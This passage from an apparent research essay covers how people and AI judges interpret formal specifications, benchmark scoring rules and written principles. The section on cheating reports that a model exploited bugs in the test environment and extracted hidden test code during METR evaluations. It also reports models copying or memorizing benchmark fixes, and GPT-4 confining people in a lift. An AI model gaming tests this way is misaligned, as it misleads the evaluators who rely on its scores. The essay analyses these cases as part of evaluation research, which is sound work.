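| 2 | no | yes |

The formula "slow U not-near" holds from step 0 because nobody is near at step 2 and the robot is slow at every step before that. An evaluator who reads "until" exclusively will expect the robot to stop being slow at step 2, and will report a violation when the robot has only been more cautious than necessary.

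The Implicit Prefix error is easier to miss. The surveys asked for a formula meaning that a red light is on exactly once, and a common wrong answer was F(red and X(G(not red))). This formula requires the light to be on at some step and off at every later step, but it also allows the light to be on at earlier steps.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 and every later step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | yes | no | yes | no |

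The light is on twice in this run, but the formula accepts the run because step 2 meets the requirement. Writing (not red) U (red and X(G(not red))) fixes the problem by requiring the light to be on at exactly one step. Greenman and colleagues saw this mistake in four of the researchers' answers in 2022, and they found the same assumption in a published robotics paper. In the later surveys, 14 people made the same mistake, some of them at the symposium.

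Error rates can also understate how many people misunderstand an operator. Some participants wrote "x U y and F(y)" where "x U y" would have been enough. The two formulas accept the same runs, so the answer counts as correct, but the extra F(y) suggests that the writer doesn't know "until" already requires y to happen.

### Everyday logic and everyday words

Researchers began testing how well people read formal specifications before temporal logic became popular in robotics. Many of the experiments in the 1990s used Z, a notation that describes software with set theory and logic. *Quantified reasoning in formal specification* (Vinter, Loomes and Kornbrot, 1997) tested whether computing scientists trained in logic and Z would make the same errors that people make with ordinary sentences. Vinter's 1998 thesis, *Evaluating formal specifications*, expanded this into a series of experiments.

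In Siu and colleagues' summary of that research, trained readers often relied on shortcuts from ordinary language, especially when a specification referred to real things. One was matching bias, the tendency to treat a case as relevant to a rule because its description shares words with the rule. A reader might wrongly think that a slow robot with nobody nearby tests the rule "if near, then slow", because "slow" appears in the rule. Years of experience predicted accuracy better than type of training. Vinter's experiments mainly measured whether people could draw the right conclusions from a formal statement, which is closer to foreseeing consequences than to reading symbols.

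Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer (2014), in *Formal Specification Comprehension*, tested reading more directly, using students on a course about formal specification. According to Siu and colleagues, the students correctly interpreted 89% of symbols, 79% of logical implications and 63% of incomplete operations. They did best on symbols, and recognising those is the easiest part of reading a specification, though the result is sometimes cited as more encouraging than Vinter's.

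If symbols cause the trouble, one could write the specification in restricted English and give each sentence pattern a fixed formal meaning. *An Empirical Study of the Intuitive Understanding of a Formal Pattern Language*, by Henkel, Hauff and colleagues, tested one such language, HanforPL. A typical requirement states that, at all times, "if R holds, then S holds after at most 1 second". Thirty-seven people, mostly computer scientists and requirements engineers, compared 17 such patterns with timing diagrams and said whether each diagram satisfied the requirement. The researchers excluded one participant who had misunderstood the task. Among the rest, people with no training in HanforPL answered 75% of the questions correctly and people with some training answered 79% correctly, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Experience with formal logic predicted scores much better, with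 a correlation of 0.65.

The researchers chose many borderline cases, so people would probably do better on typical requirements. But the borderline cases show how plain English can mislead. Suppose the requirement is that once an alarm becomes active, it stays active for at least two seconds. In a diagram, the alarm is already active at the start and switches off after one second. HanforPL allows this because the alarm never changes from inactive to active in the diagram. On the four questions that tested this point, only 11% to 17% of answers were correct.

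Readers were much more divided over whether "S holds afterwards" means that S must hold immediately after R has held for two seconds or can start later. HanforPL requires S to hold immediately, and 42% to 53% of answers were correct, so two participants picked at random would disagree about half the time. On the alarm questions, two participants would agree roughly three times in four, but almost always on the wrong answer. A developer and an evaluator could therefore read an alarm requirement the same way and both be surprised when a monitoring tool gives a different result.

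The designers of HanforPL also accidentally gave one phrase two meanings. In "R holds after at most 2 seconds", R must keep holding from then on, but in "if R holds, then S holds after at most 2 seconds", S has to hold only for a moment. About half the answers were right for the first sentence and about 90% for the second, so the second meaning seems to match how most people understand the phrase.

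Replacing a symbol with an English word can create a new mistake. In the 2022 LTL study, one class used a language that writes the "next" operator as "after". Some students put "after" between two conditions, as English speakers normally do, and got a valid formula with a different meaning. The next class used the name "next_state", and Greenman and colleagues report that this seemed to help.

### Comparing languages for writing rules

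People may find some formal languages easier than others. Czepa, Amiri and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling compliance specifications in linear temporal logic*, asked 215 students to turn rules about loans, surgery and building renovation into formal specifications. Each student used one of three languages: LTL, a language for querying streams of events, or a set of patterns such as "a precedes b". They had a week to prepare and could bring notes. Three experts graded how well each answer captured the rule's meaning.

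| Language | Average score for meaning, bachelor's students | Same, master's students |
|---|---|---|
| LTL | 28% | 31% |
| Event language | 38% | 50% |
| Patterns | 50% | 47% |

The students scored 57% to 72% for grammar, so much of what they wrote was well formed but had the wrong meaning. In each of the three languages, the bachelor's students agreed that their answer was right in 35% to 37% of their ratings, even though the scores for meaning differed so much.

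This experiment measured how well people write specifications. Christoph Czepa and Uwe Zdun had earlier tested reading in experiments with 216 participants, showing them a specification and a trace and asking whether a given verdict was correct. The patterns were again easier than LTL, with the event language in between.

Even Czepa and colleagues' own example of a correct formula seems to contain a mistake. They translate the rule "activity 2 must not happen unless activity 1 has already happened" as "(not activity 2) U (activity 1)", where U means "until". They define "until" in its strong form, which requires activity 1 to happen eventually, so the formula rejects a run in which neither activity happens, although the English rule allows it.

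### Foreseeing what a formula allows

A person who approves a specification has to consider every run it accepts, and most of the tests above showed participants only one run at a time. Siu and colleagues set 62 people the harder task, using a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team wins by reaching a flag and carrying it home while avoiding red players, who never move. Participants saw a starting position and an STL specification for the blue team's movements, and chose one of three answers:

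- valid, because every plan that satisfies the specification wins
- invalid, because no plan can satisfy the specification
- invalid, because some plan satisfies the specification but loses

The specification appeared as a raw formula, indented English text or a decision tree. A minority of participants had experience with formal methods.

On average, participants judged 45% of their 30 cases correctly, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Choosing at random among three answers would give about 33%. But half of the specifications were valid, so someone who always answered "valid" would have scored about 50%.

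Participants did lean towards "valid". They were usually right when the specification was valid and usually wrong when it allowed the blue team to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may look for one winning plan and stop when they find it. Suppose a specification requires the blue player to reach the flag within 10 steps and get home within 20. A reader could trace a safe route around the red players and conclude that the specification guarantees a win. But the specification does not mention red players, so it also allows a route that runs into one. Missing such routes is a serious problem for an evaluator, who most needs to find the runs that go wrong.

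Unfamiliar symbols do not fully explain the low scores. Participants preferred the English version but did not do significantly better with it. Those more familiar with formal methods scored only somewhat higher (the correlation was 0.28). The 13 who rated themselves most familiar were very confident, and about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

In *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tested whether people would do better if they had to construct examples. They recruited 55 people for a similar game, in which the blue player had to reach a target within 30 steps without coming next to a red player. This time the only answers were "valid" and "invalid". One group just judged the specifications. Two other groups first had to draw runs that satisfied the specification, either three winning runs to answer "valid" or one losing run to answer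 "invalid". In one of these two groups, software rejected any run that broke the specification.

| Group | Accuracy (mean ± standard deviation) | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Judged only | 62% ± 13% | 20 minutes |
| Drew runs without checks | 66% ± 16% | 36 minutes |
| Drew runs with checks | 67% ± 16% | 40 minutes |

Overall accuracy was 65% ± 15%, better than the 50% expected from guessing. Drawing runs took much longer but did not improve accuracy significantly. Each group had fewer than 20 people, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. It also tested only one session.

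The rise from 45% to 65% does not show that participants in the second study read specifications better. They chose between two answers instead of three, so guessing would have given them a higher score. Hurley and colleagues also excluded eight people who had given up. But the second study's specifications were longer, with 43 to 97 symbols compared with 17 to 49 in the first. The games also differed, so there is no simple way to adjust one average to match the other.

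Both studies mainly measure whether people foresee consequences, but participants could also fail because they misread the formula. The runs people drew help separate these explanations. In the group without checks, 34% of the runs broke the specification. Some people were off by one step on a time limit, while others ignored whole parts of the formula. A few submitted runs too short to be meaningful, so misreading doesn't explain all of the 34%.

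When a specification allowed a loss, people who wrongly called it valid were more likely to have drawn runs that satisfied it than people who correctly called it invalid. So people could follow the formula correctly and still miss the losing run. Some people gave the right answer for the wrong reason, because they had drawn a run that the formula forbids.

One participant described a better way to search, imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught. If it could not get caught, the participant checked whether it could still fail to reach the target in time. This is the right test because a specification guarantees a win only if a robot that obeys it cannot lose even by trying.

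## How unsettled terms change evaluation results

A benchmark's tests and scoring code are also a formal specification, because they accept some runs and reject others. A reader can check a capture-the-flag rule by imagining a robot that tries to lose, and can check a benchmark in the same way by imagining a system that tries to pass without doing the task. AI systems now actually produce runs that pass this way, and evaluators have to decide how to count them. Even though the scoring code is exact, people can then disagree about what "success" means, as they did about "fair" in the dispute over COMPAS.

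### When passing involves cheating

The research group METR (2026) faced this problem in June when it evaluated OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. METR reports a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

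METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy the task disallows. On one task, Sol put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

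| How cheating counts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, METR's standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all, because METR discards the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | not reported |

An invented example shows how the rule can matter so much. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at each of three task lengths, and every attempt that cheats also passes the tests.

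| Task length | Honest successes | Cheating | Honest failures | Success rate if cheating fails | If discarded | If it succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 9 | 0 | 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 4 hours | 5 | 3 | 2 | 50% | 71% | 80% |
| 16 hours | 2 | 6 | 2 | 20% | 50% | 80% |

The time horizon is 4 hours if cheating counts as failure. If the evaluator discards the attempts that involved cheating, it is 16 hours, but only four attempts at the longest tasks remain to support that figure. If cheating counts as success, the success rate never falls to 50%, so the evaluator has to guess how long tasks would need to be for that to happen. METR had similar trouble. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating left it with no data for several informative long tasks, and its 270-hour figure is far beyond the range in which it considers its tasks reliable.

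The standard rule, which counts cheating as failure, suits someone deciding which tasks to give the model. A customer who asks for a working program does not get one if the model only finds the answer key. But the rule may understate what Sol can do, since a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly. Counting cheating as success measures how well the model can satisfy the scoring code rather than how well it can do the task. An evaluator who discards the cheating attempts has to assume that the rest are typical, which is doubtful if the model cheats more on harder tasks. The evaluator has to choose how to count an unclear run, as with a log that ends before an "eventually" condition is met.

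METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It used other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that Sol's abilities were not far beyond those of other leading models.

People who agree to count cheating as failure still have to agree on which attempts involved cheating. METR believes that the exact wording of a task's instructions can affect how often a model cheats. If the instructions do not say that a file is off limits, a developer could reasonably object if an evaluator counts reading it as cheating.

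### How much of the software is the model

An evaluator can have a clear scoring rule and still be unclear about what the rule applies to. To play a game, for example, a language model needs a harness, the software that shows it the game, passes on its moves and determines what it can remember.

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, consists of simple turn-based games without instructions. A player's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, reports that Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another on the same games.

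The lower score comes from the Standard harness, which gives every company's model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The higher score comes from the Provider Adapter harness, which also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses the conversation when it gets long.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) uses tests of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to explain why these features matter. The official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again at each move. It could see a record of its moves with brief notes, but once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the conversation instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to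 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

Astra's two headline scores also differ in reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts. The 62.7% is for "max" effort and the 99.9% is for "high".

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |

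The harnesses' scores differ by 36 points when both run at "max" effort and by 80 points when both run at "low". "Astra's score" is therefore ambiguous without at least the harness and the effort level. Small differences in the last column may be noise, because ARC Prize uses a single run instead of averaging several.

ARC Prize defends the Standard harness as a fair way to compare companies, and believes that a future system with general intelligence should solve the games under these conditions. According to The Decoder, the foundation excludes custom harnesses from its official leaderboard because it wants the benchmark to measure the model's intelligence, not that of the people who built the harness. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known game with a hand-crafted harness and 0% on an unfamiliar game.

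This is a strong argument against harnesses built for particular games. It is weaker against the Provider Adapter, since OpenAI uses the same features in its ordinary products. Human players also remember what they were thinking on the previous move, so keeping the model's reasoning arguably makes the comparison with people fairer. However, ARC Prize can read the notes a model keeps under the Standard harness but cannot see the reasoning that the Provider Adapter preserves.

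ARC Prize now sensibly publishes both scores with labels, but the labels are easily dropped when people quote the scores. OpenAI's launch announcement said that Astra had saturated the benchmark at 99.9%. Many people, including TNW, then compared this with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges. Sol's 7.8% came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. The improvement is still enormous, but smaller than the one people read about.

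### Tests that reject correct programs

In coding benchmarks, "solved" usually means that a program passes a set of tests. SWE-bench takes real problem reports from 12 open-source Python projects, together with the tests that programmers wrote when they fixed each problem. The model sees the report and the code but not the tests, and its changes have to make those tests pass without breaking anything that worked before. In 2024 OpenAI had experts review 1,699 of these problems, filtered out the ones with unfair tests or vague descriptions, and published a set of 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

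That review missed many faults. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and the audit found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 82 of them (59.4%). The rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower, because OpenAI audited only problems that o3 often failed. But those 82 alone are 16.4% of the benchmark's 500 problems, and the audit did not cover the other 362.

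The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that passes only if the program is written in one particular way. One report is a request for a diagram tool to show the type hints in Python code. The programmers who originally fixed this wrote a function called "get_annotation", and their tests import a function with that name, which the report never mentions. If a model made the tool draw correct diagrams but gave the function another name, the tests would stop with an error before checking any diagram.

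Another 18.8% of the audited problems had tests for features the description leaves out. In one, the description covers only a missing solution to a type of equation, but the tests also cover two other repairs the original programmers made at the same time. Both kinds of tests are incomplete by the standard used for translated formulas, because they reject programs that the person who reported the problem would accept.

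A model can pass such tests if it has memorized the original fix. One problem, from the web software Django, requires an "edit_only" parameter that the description does not explicitly specify. In its reasoning on this problem, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added the parameter around version 4.1. All the leading models that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. A high score therefore partly reflected what a model had seen in training. OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended another, SWE-bench Pro.

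It later withdrew that recommendation too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro as possibly broken. AI agents then investigated these, with a researcher making the final judgement, and found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Human engineers, five to a task, found 249, or 34.1%, so even "broken" had no settled meaning. The two reviews differed most over tests that are unsound because they check too little and accept programs that only partly fix the problem. The engineers named such tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents did so in 4.1%.

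The best pass rate on these tasks was 80.3%, or about 587 of the 731. Even by the lower count of broken tasks, only 531 were not broken, so the best model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Weak tests, lucky guesses, memory or copying may explain these passes. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models copied fixes from the projects' own records of past changes.

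The engineers in these audits could identify correct programs that the tests missed. One might therefore prefer to describe the task in ordinary language and let competent graders decide whether a program is correct.

### Grading against written principles

Developers already do this for behaviour that no set of tests could cover. OpenAI's Model Spec is a long English document describing how its models should behave, with principles such as "assume best intentions". *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) examined how consistently AI graders apply the spec.

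The researchers began with a list of more than 3,000 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, and sampled 150,000 random pairs. Language models then wrote requests that brought the two values in each pair into conflict. In one request, a user wants a paragraph for a board meeting that promises a 50% saving from moving to the cloud, with no caveats. This produced over 410,000 scenarios, including a more varied subset of 300,000.

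Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each received the complete Model Spec and judged 5,000 responses by OpenAI's models. Claude found fault with 48.1% of the responses, Gemini with 36.5% and o3 with 35.5%. Claude and o3 agreed on 67.5% of the responses, Claude and Gemini on 72.4%, and o3 and Gemini on 76.8%. If Claude and o3 had flagged responses at random at the same rates, they would have agreed on about half. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.42 for the three models.

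In one case, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the response provided one. One grader, o3, accepted the response because it contained nothing false. Another, Claude, rejected it because omitting well-established theories conflicts with the Model Spec's emphasis on factual accuracy. Zhang and colleagues report that most of the disagreements they checked came from different interpretations, not oversights.

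The rule for combining the graders' verdicts changed the results even more. Zhang and colleagues looked for scenarios in which all five OpenAI models failed, since this might indicate a fault in the Model Spec itself. Among the scenarios where the models' responses differed most, all five failed in 9.7% if a majority of graders had to object to a response, and in 49.4% if one objection was enough. These scenarios are deliberately difficult, and graders would probably agree more often about ordinary requests.

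Later work has found similar disagreement. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Clifford and colleagues in which different systems applying the same written principles agreed only 73% of the time.

Graders can also contradict themselves, for example by finding that a response breaks none of the rules but violates them as a whole. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) measures this with simple formal logic. If a response violates one rule, it violates the whole set. If it violates none but the grader is unsure about at least one, the grader should be unsure about the set. An evaluator can adopt this logic while leaving every rule in English. But even the first condition is open to dispute, because the Model Spec ranks its principles, and a reader could think the document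 requires breaking a lower one to respect a higher one.

### Rewriting rules until readers agree

In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) adapted 56 rules from Anthropic's published principles for Claude and asked five language models whether responses in real conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, the models' answers differed in more than half of the conversations. For the rule "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", they differed in over 85%.

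The first remedy was to tell all five models how to interpret the rules. He and colleagues wrote 12 interpretive strategies, most of them based on the canons that judges use to read statutes. One strategy, for example, is to read a rule narrowly and stick to its text, and another is to read it broadly in light of its purpose. On the five rules that had caused the most disagreement, the models disagreed the most, or nearly the most, when they were given no strategy. The benefit depended on the rule, and only a few strategies helped with "solely for humanity's benefit".

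The second remedy was to rewrite the rules. The researchers prompted one model with each of the 12 strategies in turn to simulate 12 readers. Another model proposed new wordings, and the researchers selected those that produced more agreement among the readers. They measured disagreement by entropy, which is 0 when all 12 readers agree, about 0.41 when one dissents, and 1 when they split six to six.

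| Original rule: "Your response must…" | Entropy | Revised rule: "Your response must…" | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| discourage and oppose torture, slavery, cruelty… | 0.265 | not promote or condone torture, slavery, cruelty… | 0.027 |
| respect everyone's privacy, independence, reputation… | 0.345 | not infringe upon anyone's privacy, independence, reputation… | 0.096 |
| minimize overall threats to humanity | 0.413 | prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity | 0.033 |

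Most of the seven people who reviewed these revisions saw no substantial change in meaning. But under the first rule, a soup recipe violates the original, read literally, because it does nothing to discourage or oppose torture, while it easily complies with the revision. Readers may agree more about the new rule partly because it demands less. That is probably an improvement for soup recipes, but if a user asks for advice on running a prison, whoever wrote the original might have wanted the response to actively oppose cruelty. He et al. acknowledge that greater consistency does not guarantee that a rule matches its author's intent.

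It is hard to judge how well a rule will work by reading it. Dong and colleagues measure a policy's ambiguity by asking people or simulated readers whether it permits particular cases. If the average answer for a case is x, where 1 means "permits" and 0 means "prohibits", the case's score is 4x(1 − x). This is 0 if everyone agrees and 1 if opinion splits evenly. The policy's ambiguity is the average score over all the cases. They also wrote some policies that sound decisive but cause disagreement, and others that sound vague but do not. The case-based scores distinguished the two kinds, but a language model that rated the wording directly did not.

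### The case for leaving terms open

Some scholars think making every term exact is the wrong goal. In *Law Informs Code* (2022), John Nay argues that AI developers should learn from legal standards, such as "drive reasonably", as well as from exact rules, such as a numerical speed limit. A speed limit of 60 permits a driver to do 60 in thick fog, because whoever set it did not account for fog. "Drive reasonably" covers fog, ice and any other conditions, and past court decisions show how people apply it. On this view, a standard conveys its author's intent better than any list of rules could.

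Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield make a related argument in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018). No contract covers every situation, but people can still work for each other because laws and social norms fill the gaps. A worker hired to carry boxes will walk around a vase in the way even though the contract never mentions vases, while a robot rewarded only for moving boxes has no reason to. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that a longer list of rewards cannot solve this problem by itself, and that AI systems need some way to learn and apply the norms that fill the gaps in human contracts.

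This seems right about what developers should want from a system. The SWE-bench audits also support it, because engineers who shared a sense of what a good fix looks like could correct the exact tests. But the argument assumes that a standard's reader shares its author's norms. He and colleagues describe putting GPT-4 in charge of a lift under Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to let a human come to harm. When a couple wanted to go to the lobby during a virus lockdown, GPT-4 locked them in the lift for their own safety.

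He and colleagues accept that vague standards can be useful because they adapt to situations nobody foresaw. But they note that courts have appeals, precedents and records of what legislators intended, which limit how differently judges can read a standard. The training methods they examined had nothing comparable. Dong and colleagues examined two large public discussions and found that more ambiguous statements did not attract broader support, contrary to the idea that vagueness helps people with different views agree on a text.

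Shared practice works well in some evaluations. In *GIM* (2026), five AI judges graded answers to a broad set of problems. Their agreement, measured by a pairwise version of kappa, was 0.868 for quantitative reasoning and still 0.682 for more subjective criteria about whether an answer respected certain constraints. The judges also ranked the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.996. An evaluator who only wants to know which model is better may therefore not need exact criteria, provided the judges do not make the same mistakes. Agreement on the ranking is not enough to decide whether a particular system broke a particular rule.

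Unsettled terms can divide even professional examiners, who share training and a marking regulation. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three examiners and three AI judges marked essays from the Thai bar exam. All six noticed that a candidate had failed to name a particular citation, but the regulation did not specify the mark band for such an answer. One examiner marked it strictly, two put it in the upper band, and the AI judges put it in the middle. The same split appeared on all three disputed answers to that question, and again in a larger group of 29 raters.

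All of these readings are consistent with the regulation, and each rater applied one reading consistently. More readers cannot settle the question, just as they cannot for the empty word in HumanEval's task 154. Somebody with authority over the exam has to add a sentence about missing citations. ARC Prize has similar authority over its own leaderboard and can require a label on every score there, but it cannot decide which of the two scores a developer quotes in an announcement.

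## Procedures for finding and removing differences in reading

The disagreement among the Thai bar examiners became apparent only after they had marked the essays. A developer and an evaluator can look for differences in how they read a specification before they accept it. If each can write their reading as a formula, a computer can do most of the comparison.

### Comparing two formulas

An equivalence checker takes two formulas and either proves that they accept the same runs or returns a run that only one of them accepts. Suppose the developer of the warehouse robot uses the strong "until", which requires the person to leave, and the evaluator uses the weak one, which does not:

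- Developer: G(near implies (slow U not-near)) and F(dock)
- Evaluator: G(near implies (slow W not-near)) and F(dock)

Any run that satisfies the developer's formula also satisfies the evaluator's, so the checker only has to look for a run that satisfies the evaluator's formula and violates the developer's. In such a run, the robot docks at some step and is slow whenever somebody is near, and somebody is always near from some step onwards.

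There are infinitely many runs, but automata reduce the search to a finite number of states. The checker turns the evaluator's formula and the negation of the developer's into automata, then combines them into one automaton that accepts only the runs it is looking for. Four states are enough here, because the automaton only has to record whether the robot has docked yet and whether the person who never leaves has arrived. It accepts a run that reaches the state where both have happened and stays there forever. The checker searches for a path to that state and could return this run:

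| Step | near | slow | dock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no | yes | yes |
| 1 and every later step | yes | yes | yes |

The robot docks and then stays slow beside a person forever. The two parties now have to decide whether they want to allow this.

An automaton has finitely many states, so an infinite run must keep returning to some of them. If any run distinguishes two formulas, then one made of a finite beginning and a repeating loop does too. The checker can therefore write down a distinguishing run whenever one exists, even though the run is infinite.

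Two formulas are simpler to tell apart on finite traces than on infinite ones. Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, run the automata for both formulas side by side and look for a trace that ends with exactly one of them in an accepting state. For a U b and F(b), the shortest such trace has two steps, with neither a nor b true at the first and b true at the second.

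The main difficulty is that the automata can grow exponentially with the length of the formula. In 1985 A. Prasad Sistla and Edmund Clarke proved that deciding whether an LTL formula has any satisfying run is PSPACE-complete, and checking whether two formulas are equivalent is equally hard. The memory a checker needs grows only polynomially, but every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. Short formulas are rarely a problem. *Teaching LTL and ω-automata with Spot* (2026) shows how to find ten formulas equivalent to "a U b" by generating random formulas and checking each one.

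For some richer languages, no program can always decide whether two formulas are equivalent. If formulas can use whole-number variables of unlimited size and compare their values from one step to the next, they can describe the run of any computer program. One formula could then accept exactly the runs in which a certain program starts and eventually halts, while another accepts nothing. The two are equivalent exactly when the program never halts, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can decide this for every program. Temporal logics for continuous time, such as STL, are also undecidable in general if a formula can require a response after exactly one second. The parties can often avoid the problem by limiting the numbers, for instance to whole centimetres from 0 to 1,000.

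Two formulas may also differ only on runs that cannot happen. If everyone leaves the warehouse at the end of each shift, the strong and weak versions accept the same possible runs. Roy and Huang call such formulas equivalent relative to an environment, and their checker can restrict its search to the runs that a model of the environment allows. The result then depends on the model's accuracy. If the model omits a night watchman who sometimes sleeps next to the dock, the checker misses a real difference between the formulas.

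More often, the procedure fails because somebody writes the wrong formula. Suppose the evaluator thinks the person may stay forever but writes U, as many people do. The checker will compare two identical formulas and correctly report that they are equivalent.

### Asking about cases

People who cannot write an accurate formula may still be able to say whether a run is acceptable. *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, by Prasad, Austen and colleagues, describes PICK, a tool that uses such judgments to choose between formulas. The user describes a requirement in English, and a language model writes about four candidate formulas. PICK merges equivalent candidates and shows the user pairs of examples chosen to distinguish the rest. The user accepts or rejects each example, or marks it as unsure. PICK drops a candidate after two answers that contradict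 it, and stops when only one candidate remains and has enough support, or when none remain.

PICK works only for languages in which a computer can decide whether two formulas are equivalent and find examples that one accepts and the other rejects. Prasad and colleagues tested it on LTL, access-control policies and regular expressions, which are formal patterns for text. In the test on regular expressions, one group of 50 people chose from a list of four candidates without help. Two other groups of 50 used PICK, one with the list hidden and one with it visible. The table gives the share of people who reached the right answer.

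| Task | List only | PICK, list hidden | PICK, list visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words with a "b" in every even position | 22% | 72% | 60% |
| 24-hour times | 62% | 84% | 66% |
| Calendar dates (no candidate was correct) | 26% | 66% | 70% |
| Variable names | 50% | 58% | 58% |

PICK helped a lot with the even positions and the dates, but it made no significant difference for variable names. Thirteen people in the group without PICK said they regularly used regular expressions, and none of them got both the even positions and the dates right. The result for dates may overstate PICK's benefit, because the right answer was to eliminate every candidate, and a user who makes enough mistakes will do that too.

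For LTL, Prasad and colleagues report that novices using PICK matched people with training. In *Eventually, Understanding*, Prasad, Greenman and colleagues report that participants had to judge a median of 8 examples with three candidates, 10 with seven and 13 with nine. The participants knew essentially no LTL and saw only traces, which suggests that an evaluator could consult warehouse staff in the same way.

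TiCoder, described in Lahiri's *Intent Formalization* (2026), applies a similar method to programs. A language model writes several programs and tests from a request, and the user says whether each test should pass. For the request "find the shared elements from two lists", TiCoder might show the user a test in which [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. If the user says the test should not pass, TiCoder discards the programs that keep duplicates.

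Lahiri reports that people judged AI-written programs correctly about twice as often with TiCoder. The figures come from a study by Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, in which 15 people were given three small tasks each. Each task was to find the one correct program among five suggestions. Lahiri describes the participants as professional developers, but nine came from academia.

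| Help from TiCoder | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 40% |
| Participant says whether a test should pass | 84% |
| Participant supplies the right output for a test | 64% |

Only the improvement from 40% to 84% was statistically significant. The study was small, and the researchers chose tests they knew would expose one or two wrong programs. Participants who answered correctly then had three or four programs to choose from instead of five, which made the task easier.

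Participants made more mistakes when supplying outputs than when judging proposed ones. One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. When TiCoder asked whether [1, 2, 4, 6] should give 0, everyone correctly said yes. When participants had to supply the answer themselves, half said 3. Such a mistake eliminates every correct program. PICK reduces this risk by requiring two contradicting answers before it drops a candidate. *Choose, Don't Label* (Barnaby, Ding and colleagues, 2026) also treats labelled examples as error-prone, and proposes asking users to choose between descriptions of a program's behaviour.

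A few questions can narrow down a large set of candidate formulas if the user answers them correctly. Roy and Huang tested their method on 36 formulas with a simulated user who made no mistakes. After ten initial examples, the method needed an average of 6.2 further answers when any trace was allowed, and 2.5 when the traces had to be possible in a simulated environment. There were up to 5.1 million candidates. However, the program was given the size of the target formula to within one symbol, which a real user could not usually provide.

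Questions about cases can also reveal why someone misreads a formula. Prasad, Greenman and colleagues built the LTL Tutor, a free website with questions whose wrong answers match known misconceptions. For example, a learner might have to translate "the robot's motor is always on until it reaches the destination", which implies that the motor stops on arrival. The correct answer is "G(on U (not-on and dest))". Someone who thinks that "until" makes the motor stop will probably choose "G(on U dest)", which allows the motor to keep running. The tutor then displays an explanation of the mistake and a trace, and selects more questions to test for the same misconception. A developer and an evaluator could both use it before they discuss a formula, although it can diagnose only the misconceptions in its catalogue.

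### A definition and a program that follows it

The parties can also agree to accept one program's verdict. They have more reason to trust the program if it comes with a precise definition of a correct verdict and a proof that the program follows the definition. *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning* (Abdulaziz and Koller, 2022) provides both for part of PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. A PDDL problem describes a starting state, a goal and the available actions. A planner proposes a schedule of actions, and a validator checks whether the schedule is possible and reaches the goal.

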